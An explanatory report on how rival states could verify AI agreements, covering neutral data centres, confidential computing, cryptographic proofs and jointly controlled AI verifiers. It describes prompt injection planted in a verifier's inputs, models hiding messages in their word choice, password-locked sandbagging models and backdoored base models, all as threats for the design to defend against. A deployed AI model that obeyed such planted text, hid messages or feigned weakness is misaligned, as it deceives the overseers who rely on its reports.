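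A pod's boundary can also limit what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections between them and a very slow connection to the outside. If the outside connection carries one megabyte a second, a model that writes 10,000 words a second needs only about 6% of that. But if the pod were used with other pods to train a model with 100 billion weights, it might have to send 200 gigabytes after each training step, which would take more than two days. A cheat could compress the data or send it less often, so the limit would have to account for improvements in training methods.

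The container is the most speculative option. Inspectors would check it at a shared facility, and an army would then move it to a secret location. From there, the container would keep reporting that nobody had tampered with it. The rival might still find it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting exactly when the container's sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder.

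### One question, from sealed data to erased memory

Suppose State A wants to know whether State B split a large training run in March into two smaller ones to stay under the cap. The states have agreed on the question, an AI model to answer it, and three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

**Sealed data go in.** State B encrypts its March recordings so that only one particular machine at the neutral site can read them. The machine decrypts them and compares them with the fingerprints that State A received in March. State A has to trust that the network devices saw all the traffic. State B has to trust that nobody has copied the machine's secret key, because anyone with a copy could read everything. Even without the key, State A could learn how busy State B's chips had been from the size of the delivery, unless State B padded every delivery to the same length.

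**Both states confirm the code.** The machine sends each state an attestation, signed with a key inside the chip, that lists the fingerprints of the software, the model's weights and the question. Each state compares the list with its own copy. Both states have to trust the chip and its key, because an attacker who stole the key could sign a false list. A correct list also would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the states approved it.

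**The AI reads the data and answers.** This step requires the most trust, because neither state can prove that the model will judge correctly. State B also wrote some of what the model reads, and could include text telling the model, for example, to treat the two runs as unrelated. Language models sometimes obey such text. A small checking program could confirm a "yes", but could not detect whether State B had tricked the model into answering "no".

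Secrets can leak during this step without passing through the network. According to Harack and colleagues, measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the chip encrypts its memory. The site would therefore have to hide the detailed power readings from both states and release only totals.

**Only the model's answer should leave the site, and it should be one of three fixed answers.** A free-form report could carry a hidden message in its choice of words. If it had 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, it could carry any of about a million messages. Giving one of three fixed answers each month allows only 531,441 combinations over a year, and a captured model would have to give false answers to use most of them. The site should also release each answer at a fixed hour, since a longer calculation might suggest that the model had found something.

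Honest answers can also reveal too much if State A is free to choose the questions, for the same reason that the UK-Norway device needed a fixed threshold. The agreement must therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

**The machine erases the data.** One way to prove this is to fill the machine's memory with random numbers and then have the machine return them. If ten gigabytes of State B's records are still in a 1,000-gigabyte memory, only 990 gigabytes of random numbers will fit, and the machine cannot return the rest. This proof works only if State B knows how much memory the machine has, so a hidden memory chip would defeat it. Destroying the memory after each check would be safer but more expensive.

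If the states dispute a result after the data has been erased, they can repeat the check on exactly the same data, perhaps at a second neutral site, because State B still has the recordings and State A still has their fingerprints. They therefore don't need a permanent shared store of secrets, as long as the agreement treats the loss of a recording as a violation.

If the answer is "cannot tell", State B might allow a human assessor to see part of the data inside the site and give a one-word verdict. Nobody can wipe the assessor's memory, so Harack and colleagues consider safeguards. These range from banning the assessor from working for any government or major AI company for some years to making the assessor live for years in an isolated place under State B's supervision. They think the harshest of these would be unworkable except in a crisis that nothing else could resolve.

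### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense work. Both estimates assume that governments are determined to succeed. Harack and colleagues also acknowledged that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build the neutral data centre. It would have to withstand the best hackers of two great powers, and the team knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand those of even one. Any signal sent out of the site for monitoring would be another possible leak.

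The estimates are therefore most useful as a guide to how long construction might take if the security problems can be solved. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious and called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They added that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, which would let an agreement start sooner but expose more secrets.

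### Chips that keep secrets from their owners

With confidential computing, the states would need less special equipment. A chip with this feature keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. Nvidia already sells AI chips that can do this, and the neutral data centre would probably rely on them too.

The method has worked between organisations that are not enemies. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data they kept secret from one another. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but should not be used to protect state secrets, because it was not designed to resist the great powers. In October 2025 academic researchers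 published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. It stole attestation keys from Intel processors and signing keys from protected software running on AMD processors.

Such an attack requires physical access to the machine. A host always has that in its own data centre, but would not have unsupervised access at a neutral site with guards and cameras from both states. This is a strong argument for doing the most sensitive checks at a neutral site.

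### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the machine. State B would run the agreed model on its records and produce a mathematical proof that the model gave the answer "no". State A could check the proof on its own computer without learning anything else. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

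Zero-knowledge proofs take a very long time to generate for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would normally take seconds at most. At that rate, a single machine would need more than 28 years to prove a million passes. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged such proofs impractical at scale, but thought a dramatic improvement could make them the best method available.

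Another cryptographic method splits the data into scrambled shares and has several computers work on them together, so that none of them can read the data. Ye Dong and colleagues' *Puma* (2023) used three computers and took about five minutes to produce one word fragment from a model with 7 billion weights. The data stays secret only if no two of the three operators pool their shares, so two rival states would still have to find a third operator they both trusted.

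Even if proofs took less computation, they would not be enough to verify a cap on training. A proof that State B ran one computation correctly does not show that it ran no others. The states would still need network devices or inspectors to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### A capable model as the trusted third party

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind take almost the opposite approach in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They propose that people who do not trust one another give their secrets to a capable AI model, as they might to a trusted lawyer. The model would have limits on its inputs and outputs, explicit controls on where information flows, and no memory from one task to the next.

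A classic cryptography puzzle shows the difference: two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers can solve this with a procedure that keeps both figures encrypted. Under the Google proposal, both millionaires would enter their figures into the model, which would output who was richer and keep neither figure. Shumailov and colleagues report that their approach can already solve some simple problems of this kind. But it is most useful for problems that nobody can turn into a practical cryptographic procedure, such as judging from thousands of messages whether a project was military.

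This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one. A mathematical proof underpins a cryptographic procedure's protection of the figures, while the model protects them only if it behaves as expected and its restrictions hold. The restrictions can limit what a model that secretly favours one side gives away, but they cannot ensure that its answer is true. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought that an AI system trusted by both sides could verify complicated claims without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology developed favourably. For two rival states, the idea is best seen as describing the software inside the neutral data centre. They would still need the building, the guards and the checks on the model.

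In 2026 Forethought published a sketch of a confidential AI auditor based on the same idea. The auditor would examine sensitive material for parties who could not show it to one another, and report only what they had agreed to disclose. It would suit companies as well as states, and companies might be better first customers because a mistake would cost them money rather than start a war.

### A joint paper by American, Chinese and British researchers

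On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from the three countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify commitments about advanced AI. It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by these names, human inspectors belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network devices and the neutral data centre to the third.

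Shih and colleagues describe the three approaches as complementary. The neutral data centre is an example, because it would need inspectors to watch the building and cryptography to protect the data. They say that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything. It matters mainly because researchers from both rivals wrote it, and they now share a vocabulary for the problem and an interest in developing the tools in a way that both sides can trust.

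### The sceptics' case

No advanced AI chip yet has a design that both the United States and China trust. The two countries could try to make one together, but the leading chip designers and manufacturers guard their methods, which their governments regard as strategic assets. Older, simpler chips would be easier to check but much slower. Putting AI chips inside trusted enclosures only partly solves the problem, because the untrusted chips still do the calculations.

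Both states would also depend on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, or on Huawei. A flaw in one company's chips could defeat several safeguards at once. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheat could evade 20% and 5% of the time, and therefore both only 1% of the time. If there were also a 2% chance that the cheat knew of a flaw in a chip used by both checks, the chance of evading both would rise to about 3%, mostly because of the shared chip.

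The most serious objection is that the host could cheat before any data reach the neutral site. A matching fingerprint proves that a recording is the one the device made, but the host could still misrepresent what the recording means. The host could hide information in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like harmless rounding error. It could train a model to seem weak until someone types a password, then submit that model for testing. Or it could do the forbidden work in an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims that outsiders can detect a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it relies on a single analysis for this claim and acknowledges that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

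AI systems that use the internet are also difficult to verify. Harack and colleagues concede that their plan cannot, by itself, verify computations that rely on outside tools, because the system can bring in and send out data in ways the inspectors might not recognise. This was a modest exception in 2025, but AI agents now do much of their work with outside tools. A treaty that capped training could ban connections to outside tools during training runs, but such a ban would be much harder under a treaty that governed how states use their finished models.

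*How to Catch a GPU* warns that law, commerce and sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. For example, a company might sue to keep inspectors away from its customers' data, or a parliament might refuse to let a rival's engineers install devices in the country's largest data centres.

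## Who builds, updates and controls a shared verifier

A neutral data centre would give two states a place to run a shared verifier. They would still have to agree on who makes the model, who may change it and who can switch it off.

### Four ways to divide the work

State A could build the verifier and let State B inspect it, or both states could leave the job to a third country or an international agency. They could also build one system together. Or each could build its own, and both systems could judge the same evidence.

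| | State A builds, State B inspects | A third party builds | Both build together | Each builds its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | State A selects them, State B reads them | Third party | Both approve them | Each selects its own |
| Training | State A | Third party | Both repeat the run and compare results | Each trains its own |
| Testing | State B, within the access it negotiates | Third party, plus any tests it permits | Both | Each tests its own, and both use agreed cases |
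| Hardware | State A supplies it, State B examines it | Third party | Both check every part | Each supplies a machine to a site that both watch |
| Updates | State A writes them, State B can refuse them | Third party | Both must approve | Each updates its own after giving notice |
| Shutdown | State A, unless State B also gets a switch | Third party | Either state, or only both, as they agree | Each can stop only its own |

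When State A builds the verifier, State B has to find anything State A has hidden in it. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that this can take years even when the supplier cooperates. The arrangement is easier to accept if the verifier checks only State B's sites, as the American X-ray machine did at Votkinsk, because State A then has no reason to make it miss violations. State B would still have to worry about leaks and false accusations.

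A third party that built the verifier would hold nearly all the power over it. Crypto AG's customers relied on a third party in this way, and it sold them rigged encryption machines. An international agency is probably safer than a company if it employs people from both states who can see one another's work. Building the verifier jointly gives both states the best evidence about what went into the model, but it also helps each of them learn how to deceive it, and it gives little protection to a state whose engineers are far less skilled than its rival's. Building separate systems requires the least trust in the rival's engineers, but each system has to read both states' secrets, and the states need a rule for cases in which the verdicts differ.

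### What earlier treaties chose

Two rival states have usually preferred to check each other's compliance themselves. In a June 2026 analysis for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties.

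Two states can negotiate how to treat each other's inspectors, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of states, which is one reason to give inspections to a shared institution. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another.

An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably start with each country's own inspectors and AI systems, while one with dozens of members would probably need an agency. But these figures measure what negotiators chose, not which inspectors caught more cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union also wrote many of the bilateral treaties, so the 95% partly reflects the habits of those two rivals.

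An agency would have trouble finding staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that could not hire such engineers might have to buy its verifier from a company, and the two states would then have to trust the company as well.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored verification in 31 arms agreements on a 100-point scale, using features such as the number of checks, how much access inspectors had and whether a host could refuse them. The American-Soviet START I and INF treaties scored 59 and 54, compared with 19 for the multilateral Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. But the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six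 powers scored 49 and relied on the IAEA's inspectors, so an institution can carry out intrusive inspections if the members agree to them.

States could also combine the arrangements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern a shared technical body. This body would coordinate inspections, but each country would also verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

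### Two verifiers judging the same evidence

Suppose two states each build a verifier that misses 10% of violations and raises false alarms at 2% of compliant sites, and that the two systems' errors are independent. If a flag from either system is enough to accuse a site, a violation escapes only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But a compliant site now has two chances of a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises to about 4% (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). If both systems must flag the site, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02), but the miss rate rises to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

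The systems may not be independent, however. If both states start from the same base model, one weakness in it can cause errors in both verifiers. If 5% of violations escape both systems for this reason, and each system misses another 5% for reasons of its own, both will miss about 5.3% of violations, instead of the 1% expected with independent errors. If half of the false alarms also have a shared cause, both systems will wrongly flag about 1% of compliant sites, 25 times as many as with independent errors.

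| | Either may accuse: misses | Either may accuse: false alarms | Both must agree: misses | Both must agree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 4% | 19% | 0.04% |
| Half of errors shared | 5.3% | 3% | 14.7% | 1% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| State A's system always clears State A (results for State A's sites) | 10% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| State A's system always accuses State B (results for State B's sites) | 0% | 100% | 10% | 2% |

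Deliberate tampering does more damage than errors the two systems share. If both systems must agree before a violation is declared, State A can protect itself completely by making its system clear every site in State A. If either system can declare a violation alone, State A can make its system accuse State B whenever that is useful. A backdoor in a shared base model would be worse still, because whoever held the trigger could make both systems miss the same violation under either rule.

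Separate base models would help, but Guey and colleagues' tests in Mandarin suggest that even American and Chinese models can share errors. The states can measure the overlap by giving both verifiers the same 1,000 invented violations. If each misses 100 and the errors are independent, about ten cases should get past both. If 50 get past both, the second verifier adds much less protection than it seems to. The test would probably not reveal a shared backdoor.

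The states would do better than under either voting rule if they accepted the verdict when the two systems agree and sent people to look when they disagree. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules. On average, the independent verifiers would jointly accuse about eight of the ten and fewer than one compliant site. They would disagree about roughly 41 sites, two of them violators. If people judged those 41 correctly, the states would miss 1% of violations and falsely accuse 0.04% of compliant sites. State A's system could no longer acquit or convict a site by itself, and a sudden rise in disagreements would be a sign that something was wrong with one of the systems.

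A majority vote among three independent systems would require no human inspection, and it would miss 2.8% of violations and raise false alarms at 0.12% of compliant sites. But the states would need a third builder they both trusted, much as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal needed neutral chairs.

Two AI brokers could disagree even if both worked as intended. Suppose one deal is worth 70 units to State A and 40 to State B, and another is worth 50 to each. A system that maximises the total will choose the first deal, and one that prefers equal shares will choose the second. Torges warns in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI systems developed separately may learn incompatible ideas of an acceptable bargain, and that making the systems more intelligent would not necessarily resolve the difference. States that use separate brokers would therefore have to agree on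 a rule of fairness before training them.

### An AI that rivals construct together

The idea of rivals building an AI they both trust began as a theory about how AI systems might make deals with one another. Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. Both would watch the construction of a replacement that ran that code, and the first AI would then hand over its resources to the replacement and shut down. In 2009 Wei Dai extended this to a merger, in which two AIs would negotiate the rules for a single successor, monitor its construction together, transfer everything they controlled to it, and shut down.

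The successor is attractive because it can enforce the deal. Suppose State A would win a war against State B 80% of the time. Both would be better off drawing lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the damage of a war. But if State A lost the draw, it could go to war anyway, which would raise State B's chance of defeat to 96% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). State B will therefore refuse the draw unless something can hold State A to the result. A successor that already controlled both sides' armies could enforce it.

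Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the formulas that describe how much they value each outcome. The post adds that an AI that people can shut down or alter seemingly cannot merge with one that people do not control in the same way. Two states that built an AI together would have a similar problem, because State B could not rely on the system if State A's engineers could still change it on their own.

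*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. It also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans, which would require far better interpretability than exists. Watching the successor being built proves which weights went into it, but not how it will behave. The two sides would also have to negotiate the successor's goals, and those negotiations could fail.

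A shared verifier could also be dangerous if it succeeds, because a treaty that nobody can break would also be impossible to correct. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people at every kind of work could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. If the negotiators set the cap on AI training in the wrong place, both governments might later want to change it and be unable to.

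Two states that need only a verifier can use the joint construction without transferring any power. They could generate the random numbers together, repeat the training run and compare the weights, then restrict the finished system to giving a monthly answer. The interpretability problem would remain, but an error would lead to a wrong report, which people could challenge.

Negotiators may find it easier to agree on a design early. Torges argues that today's developers know less about whom a design would favour than their successors will, so they have less reason to fight over details and more reason to accept any design that prevents a disaster. The same should apply to governments. Once State A knows that a certain error rule would have cleared three of its sites, it will prefer that rule and find principled reasons to defend it.

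### What joint research gives away

A government may fear that building a verifier with its rival will also teach the rival to build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage. It concludes that researching verification and writing shared safety procedures carry less risk than sharing computing infrastructure or testing models together. This conclusion is the judgement of a large group of researchers, who did not try to measure how much past collaborations had leaked.

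How much verification research could help a rival depends on the kind of verification. A method for proving how much computation a training run used is unlikely to help anyone train a better model, because it confirms something the developer already knows. Research that examines a model's behaviour could reveal properties its developer had not noticed, and a rival could use those. Work on verification hardware may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips, though devices that attach to any chip might avoid this.

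A shared verifier that only adds up computation is a fairly safe joint project. One that judges whether a program has a military purpose is riskier, because the engineers would have to teach it what military programs look like, and the best examples are secret. The states could train it on invented examples and old programs they have already published, but it might then fail to recognise newer work.

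Bucknall and colleagues also warn of "verification backdoors", which would let a state fake compliance whenever the other side used the joint system. They suggest developing the whole system in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This seems sensible for ordinary software, but the states might restrict access to the model so that cheats could not practise fooling it.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, offers a way to limit what shared equipment can reveal. The members agreed on the sensors and their resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

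### Dividing control so that neither side can act alone

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in extra troops or new types of weapon. The UN Command nominated two members, Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated the other two, Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

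The four members had no chair to break a tie, and they often split two against two. The Swedish and Swiss members complained that North Korea was obstructing inspections and that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues were helping it. In June 1956 the UN Command made the inspection teams leave the South, and the teams in the North also withdrew. A year later, the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995.

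Each side chose half the members, which assured both of a sympathetic voice but prevented the group from reaching any finding that either side disliked. Two AI verifiers that must agree before making an accusation would have the same weakness.

The internet's root-key ceremony divides control more successfully, though over a much simpler task. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets computers check that the translations are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the key at the top of the chain in secure hardware at two sites in the United States and does not let its own staff use it alone. Since 2010, volunteers from many countries, including China and Russia, have held the means of unlocking it. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part in a ceremony, which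 normally happens four times a year. ICANN publishes the script and broadcasts the proceedings.

The ceremony makes misuse hard to hide but cannot physically prevent it. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and a locksmith had to drill the safe open before the ceremony could go ahead. A government that seized the building could do the same. Two rival states would therefore want the machine kept somewhere neither of them controls, as well as keyholders from both.

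They would also need to choose carefully how many keyholders each action requires. Suppose there are seven keyholders, three from each state and one from a neutral country. If any three could install an update, State A could do it alone. If an update needed five, State A and the neutral keyholder would still need one of State B's people, whom State A might bribe. If it needed six, they would have to win over two. Stopping the verifier could require only three, so that either state could halt a system it believed the other had captured.

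Keyholders can control only the actions that require their approval. If State A's engineers write an update that State B's keyholders do not understand, the keyholders' signatures prove little more than that they consented.

### Updates and the power to change a model

On 25 September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute had begun when Anthropic sought limits on military uses of its models, and in August a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation. The rulings therefore do not settle how dangerous a developer's influence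 is. But a government that objects to such influence by a company in its own country is unlikely to accept a verifier that a company in a rival state can alter.

The shared verifier should run only a model whose fingerprint both states have signed, and the developer should have no remote access. Refusing all updates would not work for long, because cheats would have time to learn the model's weaknesses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

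Before approving an update, the states could run the old and new versions on 1,000 past cases and examine every verdict that changed. If 12 verdicts changed and 11 favoured State A, State B would have good reason to object, because an even-handed update would favour State A that heavily only about 0.3% of the time. This comparison would not catch a backdoor that none of the past cases triggered, so the states could also run both versions side by side on new cases for several months. The old version might have its own backdoors, but not one introduced by the update, so an unexplained disagreement between the versions would be worth investigating.

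Urgent repairs are harder to arrange. A state that discovers how to fool the verifier gains more by keeping quiet than by reporting the flaw. If the other state finds the flaw, it may want the verifier updated immediately, before its rival has had time to inspect the update. The states could switch to human inspectors until both approved the repair, which would remove the pressure to accept unfamiliar code quickly.

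### Appeal and withdrawal

A state needs a way to challenge the verifier's verdict against it before it suffers any penalty. The first step could be to run the same sealed records through the other state's system. If that did not settle the matter, inspectors could visit the site, and officials from both governments could then meet to discuss the inspectors' findings. The INF Treaty created a Special Verification Commission, which met at either country's request to resolve questions about compliance. It could not impose a decision, so an appeal of this kind works only while both states want the agreement to survive.

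States also need to be able to challenge verdicts that find no violation. An accused state will always complain about a false alarm, but no state automatically appeals when the verifier misses a violation. Each state could have a fixed number of challenges a year, to use when its own intelligence suggests that the verifier has overlooked something. The American right to open eight canisters a year at Votkinsk worked in much the same way.

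Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to request a formal inspection of a state with a powerful protector. That seems reasonable if the trigger can only start an inspection, not impose a penalty.

Withdrawal also needs rules, because either state could use the off switch to leave the agreement in practice without giving notice. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, but on 2 February 2019 the United States both gave notice and suspended its obligations, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. A state that shut off the verifier could use the following months to begin a forbidden training run. The agreement could let the other state send human inspectors within days of a shutdown, and release that state from the cap if the host turned them away.

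The states would also have to decide what happens to the verifier when the agreement ends. If they had built the model jointly, each would still have weights it could use to practise fooling such a model, and any sealed recordings at the neutral site would still contain secrets. They could destroy the weights and recordings under joint supervision, though neither state could prove that it had no other copy of the weights. Separate systems would make this easier, because each state could keep its own model and inspectors would only have to watch the destruction of the machines that had held the other side's records.
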